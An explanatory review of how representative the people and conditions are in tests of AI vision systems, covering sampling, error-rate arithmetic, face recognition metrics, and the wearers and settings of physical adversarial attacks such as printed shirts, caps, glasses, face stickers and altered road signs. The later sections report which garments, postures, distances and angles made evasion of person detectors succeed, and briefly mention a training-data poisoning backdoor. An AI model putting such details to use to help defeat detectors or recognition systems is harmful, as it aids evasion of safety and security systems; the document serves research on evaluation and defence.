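# Who and what AI vision systems are tested on: the representativeness of test populations and conditions

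## What makes a vision test representative

An AI vision system is software that draws conclusions from camera images. Cars use these systems to find pedestrians and read road signs, police forces and border agencies to recognise faces, and phone apps to name household objects. Developers and regulators test a system by running it on images or people for which they already know the right answer and counting its mistakes. The number of mistakes depends not only on the system but also on who is in front of the camera, what they are wearing, the light and the distance. Software that recognises nearly every young office worker under ceiling lights may do much worse with elderly people in a dark street.

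The *target population* is the people the system will be used on or whom its use will affect. The *test population* is the people, or images of people, it is tested on. *Test conditions* are everything else about the test: place, light, weather, distance, angle, camera, clothing and behaviour. Roughly, a test is representative if its results carry over to the target population and the conditions of real use.

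Testers can easily pick the wrong target population. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) point out in *Representation in AI Evaluations* that the user of a face recognition system may well be a police officer, and the user of a program that screens X-rays is a doctor, but most of the mistakes affect the person whose image is processed. A target population can also consist of objects. In the paper's example, a company wants to sell a model that reads road signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. If it tests only on American signs, it has no evidence of how well the model reads British ones, which follow a different standard.

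### Four meanings of one word

Statisticians have argued over representative samples since 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that a well-chosen part of a population could stand in for a full count. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the dispute and conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone", so a writer who uses it has to say who is being represented and in what respect. Four meanings of the word matter for vision tests.

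Kiaer had in mind a miniature of the population. In a *proportional sample*, each group has the same share as in the target population, so if a tenth of a city's residents are over 75, a tenth of the test subjects are too. This suits a tester who wants to know how often the system will err across everyone it is used on.

A *balanced sample* has about equal numbers from each group, whatever each group's share of the population. It suits a tester who wants to compare groups, because a proportional sample usually contains too few members of a small group to give reliable results for that group.

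Coverage is a looser requirement, met when the sample contains every relevant kind of case, in any proportions. Its purpose is to find failures, such as a type of sign that the model cannot read or a kind of headscarf that makes the detector miss a face. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, suggest measuring coverage by entropy, C = −Σ s_i log s_i, where s_i is the share of the sample in group i. With two groups and logarithms to base 2, a 90/10 split scores 0.47 and a 50/50 split scores 1, the maximum. The measure includes only the groups that the tester thought to count, and it ignores variety within them, so a thousand near-identical photographs from one country count as much as a thousand different ones.

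Finally, a tester may fill the sample with the hardest cases, such as pedestrians in dark coats at night, to learn how badly the system can fail. The resulting error rate does not predict everyday performance. A sample can also be too hard for comparing algorithms, because a test that they all fail cannot rank them. For comparisons on stored data, Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, recommend a "Three Bears" rule of choosing data that are neither too hard nor too easy.

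Researchers lean towards coverage, at least in how they describe their work. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference. Sixty-six appealed to coverage and 15 to the miniature (a paper could do both), while ten asserted that their data were representative without justifying the claim. In practice, researchers often choose data more casually. In a sample of 32 dataset papers from NeurIPS 2022, Bergman and colleagues found that about a third built on or combined existing datasets and nearly another third collected data from the web. Three of the papers explicitly considered which groups of people to include.

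They recommend combining groups with situations. For the road-sign model, the test set would include pictures of every type of sign in each country, under the lighting that country uses for its signs. A country with twice as many kinds of sign needs more pictures, so the aim is not to have an equal number from each country.

### Why the overall error rate depends on the mix

Suppose a tester divides the test population into groups. Write w_g for the share of group g in the test and e_g for the system's error rate on that group. The overall error rate is then

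E = Σ w_g e_g

which is the average of the group rates, weighted by the groups' shares. Take an invented system that errs on 1% of people in group A and 20% of people in group B. (A gap like this between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, skin tone or the like is a *demographic differential*.) If A makes up 90% of the test and B 10%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. With equal numbers from each group it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Nobody has touched the system in between.

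Both figures are correct forecasts, 2.9% for a city with a 90/10 mix and 10.5% for a city split equally. A member of group B would instead want to know that group's error rate, 20%. The mix can also affect which of two products looks better. A rival system with a 3% error rate on each group scores 3% on any mix, so it does slightly worse than the first system at 90/10 and much better at 50/50.

A tester who knows the group rates can calculate E for any population by changing the weights. This is an old idea in survey statistics. As Chasalow and Levy recount, Jerzy Neyman argued in 1934 for applying the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. The sample can be lopsided as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and can correct for it. A balanced test can therefore also yield a proportional estimate. The group rates can't be recovered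 from E alone, because an E of 2.9% is compatible with rates of 1% and 20%, with 2.9% for both groups, and with many other pairs.

Weighting has limits too. Bergman and colleagues compare it to making copies. If a test includes five members of a group and the tester counts each of them ten times, the test still has only the variety of those five people. Weighting also can't represent a group that is missing altogether.

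### How many people, and how many times each

Each group rate is itself an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose the system has a true error rate p, and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. Set this chance to 5% and take logarithms, and n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

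Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule because they might conclude that a complication they had not yet seen never happens. Mansfield and Wayman apply it to devices that recognise people, where 300 trials with no errors support a claim that the error rate is 1% or less.

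If a system makes no mistakes on 50 people from a group, the upper limit on its failure rate for that group is 3/50, or 6%. A system that fails on 6% of the group has about a one in 22 chance of making no mistakes on 50 people, and one that fails on 3% has more than a one in five chance. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 300 people in every group. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin tones make 48 groups, so the test would need 14,400 people. This is one reason why some standards set minimum numbers and most researchers test far fewer people.

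When errors do occur, a tester needs to observe at least 30 of them to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. In the invented example, 150 people from group B would be expected to produce 30 errors, but group A, with its 1% error rate, would need 3,000 people. So a balanced sample gives a less precise estimate, relative to the error rate, for the group on which the system does better.

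Both rules assume that the trials are independent, and repeated trials of one person are not. *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the ISO/IEC international standard for testing systems that recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits, states that ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000. In an extreme case, a camera never detects a particular tenth of people and always detects everyone else. If 100 people are tested once each, the standard error of the measured rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Testing each of them ten times gives 1,000 results but the same standard error, because every repeat has the same outcome as the first trial. Treating the 1,000 results as independent would wrongly put the standard error at just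 under 1 point.

Real systems lie somewhere in between, and repeat attempts are often worth having because they take little extra effort. Mansfield and Wayman estimate that testing 200 volunteers six times each takes the same effort as testing 240 volunteers once each. But a minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 images of one person, and the success rate over those frames only measures how well the system works on that person on that day.

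*SAMA* (2026), a paper on estimating heart rate from video of the face, used data in which only two people had skin-type labels. The average error was 5.5 beats per minute over 11 recordings of the lighter-skinned participant and 10.2 over 20 recordings of the darker-skinned one. Because the 31 recordings come from only two people, recorded in different conditions, this large difference may not be due to skin tone, and the paper draws no conclusion about skin tone from it.

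A test with many subjects can still be biased by how they were chosen. Many tests use a *convenience sample*, made up of people who were easy to recruit, such as the researchers and their colleagues. Open recruitment is better but is also biased. Mansfield and Wayman expect volunteers to include too few people with regular jobs, too few with disabilities or unusual features, and hardly anyone who strongly objects to the technology. They note that once a sample is large enough, this bias outweighs the remaining uncertainty from its limited size. The rule of three does not account for this bias, because it bounds the error rate only for the population from which the subjects came.

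### Stored images, mock-ups and real places

ISO/IEC distinguish three types of test, and the choice among them largely settles who gets to pick the test population.

A *technology test* runs an algorithm on stored images. Anyone with the files can repeat the test exactly and compare many algorithms on the same images. But the test covers only the people and conditions in those images, which were perhaps taken years earlier and for another purpose. If the images came without records of age or skin tone, the tester often can't add them.

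In a *scenario test*, recruited people use a whole system, including its camera, screen and instructions, in a simulation of its intended use. The tester chooses the people, can measure them, and controls the light, but needs money and a building to do so. An *operational test* takes place where the system is in use, with the people who actually turn up. It comes closest to the conditions of use, but the tester can control very little and may be unable to establish who the people were, and therefore whether the system was right about them. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) observe in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* that privacy law often prevents the tester from recording people's demographics as well. They also warn that a fault affecting only a minority can go unnoticed, even in a system already in use, if the overall figure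 is acceptable. In the formula above, w_g is small for such a group, so even a large e_g barely changes E.

### Error rates in face recognition

A face recognition system compares two images and produces a similarity score. If the score is above the *match threshold*, the system classifies the images as showing the same person. In identification, the system compares a new image with every image in a database, such as a list of wanted people. The *true positive identification rate* is how often a search for someone in the database returns the right person. The *false positive identification rate* is how often a search for someone not in the database returns a match. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A bigger database tends to raise the false positive rate, because each extra face could resemble the person by chance.

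The true positive rate is measured on people who are on the list, and the false positive rate on people who aren't. When few of the people scanned are on the list, even a low false positive rate can produce as many wrong matches as correct ones. If 10,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the list, a system with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 9 people and wrongly flags about 10. To compare groups on both rates, a tester needs some members of each group on the list and others off it. If people who aren't on the list tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in another, the same threshold will give the two groups different false positive rates.

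Some people never receive a score because the system cannot obtain a usable image of them. This is called a *failure to acquire*. A stricter image-quality check can reduce matching errors but increase these failures, so a tester who looks only at the images that passed may miss the people for whom the system works worst.

### When people and conditions interact

The arithmetic above simplified by giving each group a single error rate, but the rate can also depend on lighting. A detector might miss 1% of both light-skinned and dark-skinned people in daylight, but 2% of light-skinned people and 15% of dark-skinned people at dusk. A tester who recruited equal numbers from both groups but tested only at noon would find no difference between them. Another who tested at noon and at dusk, but only with a few light-skinned colleagues, would find that dusk hardly matters. Both would have measured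 correctly, but they would miss the 15% error rate because neither tested dark-skinned people at dusk.

Measurements on real systems show that skin tone and lighting can interact, though not always in the expected way. *True to Tone?* (2026) examined how accurately software carries a person's skin colour from a photograph to a virtual human. For the lightest skin, the error was similar under all three lighting set-ups. For the darkest, the median error in an angle used to measure skin tone rose from 11 under the best lighting to 54 under the worst. These errors are in colour reproduction, and a face detector or face matcher might behave differently. In face recognition, *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) found that over-exposure harmed performance more for darker-skinned people, while under-exposure harmed it heavily and about equally for both groups. Poor performance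 on dark skin in dim light is therefore worth testing for, but it can't be assumed of every system.

Lighting can also affect how a system compares two images. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) describes its authors' earlier finding that photographs of two different people produced more false matches when both were under-exposed or both over-exposed. If a police force's photographs of one group were usually darker, false matches for that group might rise because of how the photographs were taken. In Cook and colleagues' kiosk test, differences by skin tone appeared in the kiosk's own images but not in carefully controlled photographs of the same volunteers.

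No tester can try every combination of factors. ISO/IEC allow four ways of dealing with a factor such as light: vary it and record the effect, hold it constant, randomise it, or judge it negligible and ignore it. Holding the light constant makes comparisons between groups cleaner, but the result applies only to that light.

### Specifying, enforcing and reporting

Deciding who a test should include, making sure it includes them, and reporting who it included are separate tasks, often done by different people.

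*Specifying* means writing down the test population and conditions in advance. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recommends that creators of image sets publish a statement of purpose and desired composition before collecting anything, because they could adjust a later description to fit whatever they collected. The paper cites COCO, a widely used image set built for scene understanding. Its makers recorded nothing about the people in the pictures, so researchers who later wanted to measure fairness on it had to ask annotators to guess that information.

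*Enforcing* means making sure the test meets its specification. A tester may turn away volunteers from a group that is already full, or keep recruiting for one that is not. A regulator or customer may reject results from the wrong population. ISO/IEC recommend, but do not require, that test subjects resemble the target population demographically.

The standard requires a published result to give the demographics of the test subjects, how the tester recruited them, and how closely they mirrored the target population. A tester can therefore conform with an unrepresentative group of subjects, as long as the write-up describes it.

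*SAMA* states that its data include almost no dark-skinned people and that its results therefore do not show the method to be equitable. The paper also reports an attempt to estimate skin tone from the recordings, using the same kind of angle as *True to Tone?*, on which low values mean dark skin. The values ran from −90° to 94° and mostly tracked exposure and white balance. One dataset of light-skinned people in dim light had a median of −46°, which would ordinarily indicate very dark skin. The paper concludes that testers have to measure skin tone when they make the recording, with a colour reference and a colorimeter.

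## Wearable attacks on person and face detection, and who wore them

Security cameras and driver-assistance systems often use a person detector, software that draws a box around each person in an image and gives the box a confidence score. A face detector does the same for faces. Over the past decade, researchers have designed shirts, caps, glasses and stickers that make these detectors miss the wearer, or make face recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else. These are *physical adversarial attacks*, real objects designed to make a vision system err. Researchers usually measure their effectiveness by the *attack success rate*, the share of trials or video frames in which the system makes the intended error. Like any error rate, it depends on the test population, here the people wearing the object.

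### Seven papers and 25 known wearers

In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined seven papers to find out who had worn the attacks. They paid particular attention to work that had attracted press coverage and left out attacks on objects such as stop signs. Where a paper did not make clear who had taken part, they wrote to its authors.

Three of the papers are about hiding from person detectors. Thys and colleagues printed a patch. Wu and colleagues put patterns on T-shirts, as did Xu, Zhang and colleagues in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. The other four are about face recognition. Zhou and colleagues and Komkov and Petiushko used caps, and Sharif and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used eyeglasses.

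| Paper | Object worn | People | Details reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Patch | Unknown | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cap | 1 | None |
| Komkov and Petiushko | Cap | 10 | Age, gender |
| Xu and colleagues | T-shirt | 5 | Gender |
| Wu and colleagues | T-shirt | 1 | None |
| Sharif and colleagues | Eyeglasses | 3 | Age, gender, race |
| Chen and colleagues | Eyeglasses | 5 | None |

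The six known samples add up to 25 people, and only one paper reported race. Albert and colleagues draw three criticisms from this.

Digital tests of these attacks can't replace physical ones. In a digital test, researchers paste the pattern into stored photographs, which lets them try it on hundreds of people in an afternoon. But a pasted pattern never creases, fades in printing or turns away from the camera. Thys and colleagues did most of their testing this way. They then tried printed patches on real people, but did not say who these people were or how they controlled the test.

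None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal approval, although researchers in the United States must by law consult an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people. Albert and colleagues suspect that some authors did not think of themselves and their friends as research subjects. Only Zhou and colleagues, whose cap points infrared lights at the wearer's face, discussed possible harm, and they gave the medical risk as their reason for not recruiting many volunteers.

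Finally, the samples were small and chosen for convenience. Researchers who replied had often tested on themselves, friends or colleagues. Those who tested clothing rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the clothes were worn, so readers can't tell whether these differences matter.

### What one wearer can prove

How much a small number of wearers weakens a paper depends on what the paper claims. If a detector misses one person in a printed shirt and finds the same person again in a plain one, that proves the detector has a weakness. Repeating the test on a thousand other people would not strengthen the proof, and the detector's maker already has reason to act.

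A success rate describes a population and, like any overall error rate, depends on the mix of groups in it. A test on one person provides some evidence about the rate for that person's group, but none about the rates for other groups.

An attack that succeeds on all of a small group of wearers could still fail on much of the population. The rule of three is too rough for samples this small, but the exact equation behind it is (1 − q)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of wearers and q is the largest share of the population on whom the attack could still fail, at 95% confidence. With one wearer q is 95%, with three it is 63%, with five 45% and with ten 26%. These figures assume that the wearers are a random sample of the population, and the authors' colleagues are not a random sample.

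The seven papers made claims both about whether an attack can work and about how often it does. Thys and colleagues wrote that "security systems using similar detectors might be vulnerable to this kind of attack", and a well-controlled test on one person would support that claim. In the same sentence they wrote that their patches work "quite well" in hiding people, which is a loose claim about how often the attack works. Xu and colleagues gave an exact rate. Komkov and Petiushko put "real-world" in their title, Zhou and colleagues called their cap an "invisible mask" and their attacks "practical", and Wu and colleagues titled their paper after an invisibility cloak. Albert and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with describing their physical tests better than others did, but object that the team's public claims went further than the tests. The two eyeglass papers have titles that imply less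 about real-world use. Sharif and colleagues offered a general framework for constructing attacks, and Chen and colleagues offered a way to plant a weakness by corrupting a system's training data.

The website Boing Boing was less careful, writing that Zhou and colleagues' cap "can fool facial recognition software into thinking anyone is anyone else", although the physical test had only one wearer.

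The difference matters most to people who might rely on such an object. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* reports that several of its authors had heard from advocates who wanted to use these techniques in high-risk situations. A shirt that exploits a weakness in a detector doesn't help a protester hide from a police camera if it fails on that protester's body.

The success rate over frames overstates how well a shirt protects someone who wants to stay hidden, because a camera has to detect them only once. If a shirt hid its wearer in 57% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden through ten of them would be 0.57^10, or about 0.4%. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, but it can't exceed 57%.

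### From the screen to the shirt

Xu and colleagues filmed people walking in a shirt designed to defeat YOLOv2, a widely used detector. The pattern succeeded in 74% of frames in digital tests and 57% when printed on a shirt worn by a moving person. Against a second detector, Faster R-CNN, the corresponding rates were 61% and 47%.

The best pattern can also differ between the two kinds of test. Xu and colleagues' supplement compares three versions of a pattern that differ in smoothness. The least smooth did best on digital images, with 82%, and worst when worn, with 51%, probably because a camera doesn't capture its sharp detail well. The version that scored 74% digitally did best when worn.

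The 57% is itself an average over places. The shirt succeeded in 64% of frames indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% in a location that the designers had not used for training, with people they had not used either. The supplement counts 404, 288 and 236 frames for these settings, and

(404 × 64% + 288 × 47% + 236 × 59%) / 928 ≈ 57%

Xu and colleagues would have reported 47% if they had filmed only in the street. They tested the new location and the new people together, so the separate effect of each can't be determined from the 59%.

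The wearer's behaviour mattered at least as much as the location. In extra tests, the shirt hid a running person in 63% of frames, a crouching person in 53% and a sitting person in 32%. It worked well up to about 20 degrees from the camera and about 4 metres away, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees.

The supplement describes five people in these extra tests, two women and three men, and states that none of them appeared in the original data. They match the five people in Albert and colleagues' table. Other people therefore wore the shirt for the 57% figure, and neither the paper nor its supplement states how many.

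### Who wore the newer attacks

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how practice has since changed. Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, made printed clothes meant to fool detectors while the wearer moves freely. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested one outfit against nine defences, which are additions meant to make a detector harder to fool. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) again uses a printed patch. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) is about detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a heat-sensing one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, attacked heat-sensing cameras alone.

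| Paper | People | Details given with the tests | Ethics approval reported with the tests | Places | Light or weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 | None | No | Classroom, home, office, hallway, library, lawn | Outdoors at 10 am, 2 pm and 6 pm |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Ages 22–28, heights 178–188 cm | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | "Volunteers", no number | None | No | Office, corridor, cluttered backgrounds | Not stated |
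| *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* | 5 | None | Yes | Indoors and outdoors | Morning to nightfall |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8 | None | Yes | Indoors, city road, hillside, riverside | Sunny, cloudy, foggy |

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested more wearers in a sixth paper, *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*. They put stickers on the faces of 17 people to defeat face detectors in phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera. All 17 people consented and a review committee gave its approval. The researchers describe the group as carefully selected to give a diverse range of face appearances. An attack that worked on all of 17 randomly chosen people could still fail on up to 16% of the population.

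Four of these six papers report ethics approval, a clear improvement on the seven older papers, none of which did. Descriptions of who wore the object have not improved. Three of the seven older papers gave at least the wearers' gender, but of the five papers in the table, only Zhang and colleagues' describes its wearers at all, and none gives sex, skin tone or ethnicity alongside the tests. The comparison is rough because neither group of papers is a random sample of the field.

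Researchers now vary the surroundings far more than the people. Zhu and colleagues took 1,200 pictures in each of three kinds of weather and three landscapes, and the attack's success rate stayed between 74% and 79%. They filmed their eight volunteers at the same positions in ordinary clothes, clothes with randomly placed patches and clothes designed for the attack. Anything unusual about a wearer affects the results for all three garments, so the comparison between them is fair even with few people, but this doesn't make the success rates of 80% indoors and 77% outdoors good estimates for other wearers.

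The visible-thermal paper lists a wide range of hours and distances, but its main results average over all of them, so they don't show whether the clothes worked as well at nightfall as at noon. The patch paper reports 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle. No distance exceeds 1.5 metres, which the paper describes as far range for surveillance. It states that its patches conclusively make people invisible to detectors in real environments. Most surveillance cameras are more than 1.5 metres from the people they film, and Zhu and colleagues' clothing quickly lost its effect beyond 8 metres.

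The attacks still do better in simulation than on people. Zhu and colleagues' clothing fell from 86% in simulation to 80% and 77% when worn. The visible-thermal clothing fell from between 99% and 100%, depending on the detector, to between 61% and 79%. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of defences also changed. The defence Jedi ranked first of nine against simulated images of their strongest outfit, but fifth when two people wore it. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the simulation's lack of realism.

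A simulation can also be unrealistic because the person in it stays too still. Li and colleagues re-tested an earlier camouflage pattern on simulated people. It hid them in 97% of images when they kept one pose and in 26% when their poses varied. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had an interest in this result. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier driving simulation, in which the pedestrian stood motionless in the road as the car approached.

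Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count success differently. A detector's box counts only if its confidence score passes a cut-off, which was 0.5 for Zhang and colleagues, 0.6 in the visible-thermal paper and 0.7 for Zhu and colleagues. A higher cut-off discards more boxes, which makes the attack look more successful. The box must also overlap the person sufficiently. Li and colleagues re-tested a repeating texture from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022), again in simulation with varied poses. It succeeded in 18% of images under the usual overlap rule, but in 1.5% when almost any overlap counted as a detection. In most of the apparent successes, the detector had found the person but drawn a poor box.

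### Skin, height and fit

Albert and colleagues could think of physical reasons why some attacks might interact with skin colour or texture, but had no data to test whether they do. Such a link is more plausible for some attacks than for others.

Skin tone could plausibly affect attacks that involve bare skin. With Zhou and colleagues' infrared cap, the camera image depends on how much of the light the face reflects, though the effect of skin tone may be small because dark and light skin differ less in near-infrared light than in visible light. Ma and colleagues' stickers sit on the cheeks, so their contrast with the surrounding skin varies from person to person, and the camera's exposure may vary too. For glasses and caps, the shape of the face affects where the pattern ends up. If the aim is to pass for a particular person, the wearer's existing resemblance to that person probably matters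 too.

For printed clothing, a direct link with skin tone is speculation, since cloth covers most of the wearer. For heat-sensing cameras a link is unlikely, because skin of every colour gives off heat almost equally well. Air temperature is more likely to matter. Zhu and colleagues suggest that above about 30°C the insulating patches in their clothing come close to body temperature and fade from the image.

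Skin tone could still affect the measured success rate indirectly. Detectors miss some people in ordinary clothes, and the usual way of counting treats such a miss as a success for the attack. In an invented example, a detector misses 5% of group A and 25% of group B without any attack. A shirt then hides 60% of the people in each group whom the detector would otherwise have found. The measured success rates are

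- group A: 5% + 0.6 × 95% = 62%
- group B: 25% + 0.6 × 75% = 70%

The shirt seems to work better on group B only because of the detector. A tester can correct for this by filming the same people in ordinary clothes. If b is the miss rate in ordinary clothes and a is the miss rate with the attack, the attack's own contribution is (a − b)/(1 − b).

The correction is not always small. In the visible-thermal tests, one detector missed 0.4% of people in plain clothing in simulation and 19.6% in the physical test. With the attack, it missed 76.5% in the physical test, so the clothes hid about 71% of the people it would otherwise have found. Comparing groups requires the miss rates with and without the attack for each group, but none of the five newer papers breaks its physical results down by group.

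There is much better evidence that the body and the garment matter. Hu and colleagues had three people, two men and one woman aged 21 to 26, wear a dress, a T-shirt and a skirt with the same kind of texture. The attack's average success rate was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, because a larger garment puts more of the pattern in view. For a pattern of fixed size, the part in view would also depend on the wearer's build.

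Posture also changes how much of the pattern is visible to the camera. Zhu and colleagues' volunteers went undetected in 81% of cases when they stood with their arms hanging, and in 61% when they crossed their arms over their chests. The researchers designed the pattern on a standing model 1.75 metres tall, and the garments they compared were all the same size. They do not report how the fit varied among the eight volunteers or whether it affected detection.

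Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that body shape shifts the pattern out of place. They allowed for this by moving the pattern at random during the design, and concluded from a simulation with shifted patterns that this makes the attack resistant to differences in body shape. Their two wearers were both at least 178 cm tall, which is above the average for men in most countries, so the conclusion was not physically tested on anyone shorter.

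Li and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They designed a pattern on one person's simulated body and tried it on another's, and the success rate fell by 20–35%. They attribute the fall to differences in body shape and habits of movement. Because they compared only two people, the test can't show which difference was responsible, or how far the rate would fall for a third person. They also write that their patterns transfer to different people, but by this they mean that they could adapt an existing pattern to a new wearer instead of starting again.

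Based on these results, varying height, build, clothing size and posture is more important than varying skin tone in a test of clothing. For stickers and lights on the face, skin tone is among the most important things to vary. Viewing angle severely limited the earlier T-shirts but seems to limit newer clothing less. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports over 90% success at most angles around the body.

### Ethics boards, publishers and stronger attacks

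Albert and colleagues name two barriers to better testing. One is that researchers in this field are not a diverse group, so those who test on themselves and their colleagues get a narrow sample. They recommend recruiting beyond the laboratory, especially people who are watched more than others, such as Black people and other people of colour, trans and non-binary people, and sex workers. They also ask researchers to vary height, weight, body shape and mobility, include views from the front, side and back, and report enough detail for others to repeat the test.

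The other barrier is that nobody requires or rewards the effort. Research on public image sets often escapes ethical review, and boards that do review it tend to put privacy before fairness. A failed attack may be impossible to publish, and a larger trial delays the next paper. Albert and colleagues therefore want publishers to require authors to state the limits of their trials in the methods, the introduction and the conclusions. They cite PETS, a conference on privacy technology, which requires authors to acknowledge limitations for particular populations.

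Little in the newer papers suggests that such rules have spread. The patch paper's limitations section names only one limitation, that the patch could look more natural. Li and colleagues published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, without mentioning ethics approval. They may have had it, but the conference evidently did not require them to say so. The paper by Ma and colleagues, in a journal published by the engineering association IEEE, states on its first page that the work involved human subjects and that a committee approved it. The statement covers only approval and does not require a description of the participants.

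Ethics approval does not seem to ensure that wearers are varied or fully described. An ethics committee at Tsinghua University in Beijing approved the studies by Hu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, who all worked at the university and share a senior author, Xiaolin Hu. The 2022 paper gives the wearers' ages and sexes, the 2025 paper their ages and heights, and the 2026 paper only their number. Ethics boards usually ask whether taking part is safe and voluntary, and a study with a few similar volunteers can meet that standard as easily as one with many varied volunteers.

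Albert and colleagues also see a danger in their own advice. Better tests may lead to better attacks, which "work both ways". A shirt that reliably protects a protester will also protect someone the police have good reason to look for, and the same techniques could be turned against the groups they were meant to help. They accept the risk because they value people's control over whether they are watched more than the state's security concerns. A reader who weighs those differently could accept everything they write about sampling and still not want the tests done. They also worry that researchers who have never worked with marginalised people may harm them while recruiting participants, and they hope that ethics boards will prevent this.

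The history of these attacks supports the first worry. After researchers measured how badly older patterns failed when the wearer moved, Li and colleagues designed clothes using a wide range of simulated poses and reported 85% success on freely moving people, compared with 25% for the earlier camouflage. A careful study of failures by body shape would help clothing designers in the same way. Detector makers would also learn which wearers their systems miss, and anyone thinking of relying on such a shirt could check whether it had ever worked on a person of their build.

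## Altered road signs and the conditions in which they were tested

A test of altered road signs depends mainly on the conditions and on the system under attack, because signs don't vary in build, posture or skin tone as people do. As a car approaches a sign, the distance and angle change from one video frame to the next, and the light, weather and background differ from street to street. Researchers alter a sign by putting stickers on it or covering it with a printed poster. A *hiding attack* makes a system miss the sign, an *appearing attack* makes it report a sign that isn't there, and a *misclassification attack* makes it mistake one sign for another.

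### The dispute of 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that altered signs posed little danger to self-driving cars. They altered photographs of stop signs by three known methods, each of which adjusts the pixels of a single picture. They printed the altered and unaltered photographs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to roughly 2 and 5 metres from a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27% respectively.

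Lu and colleagues concluded that the attack fails at a distance, where the camera can no longer resolve the fine pattern. But at 1.5 metres the detector also missed 72% of the unaltered prints, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent.

They also drove towards altered posters on a real stop sign, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They reasoned that an attack would work only in a narrow range of distances, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

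In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported nearly the opposite in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They tested two systems they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one mostly on German signs. They photographed altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 and 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also filmed stop signs from a car, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and driving at up to 20 mph, and tested every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success if the system classified the sign as the specific wrong sign they had chosen, such as a 45 mph speed limit.

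| Alteration | System trained on | Success from 15 positions | Success while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | American signs | 67% | Not reported |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | American signs | 73% | Not reported |

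These rates depend on which positions were tested. The graffiti-like stickers failed at five of the eight positions within 10 feet and at none of the seven positions farther away. Eykholt and colleagues would have reported a success rate of 38% if they had tested only within 10 feet, and 100% if they had tested only from 15 feet outward.

The two teams had also attacked different kinds of system. Lu and colleagues mainly attacked a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers, which only name what is in a picture, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos, so that only the system changed. Both detectors found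 the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

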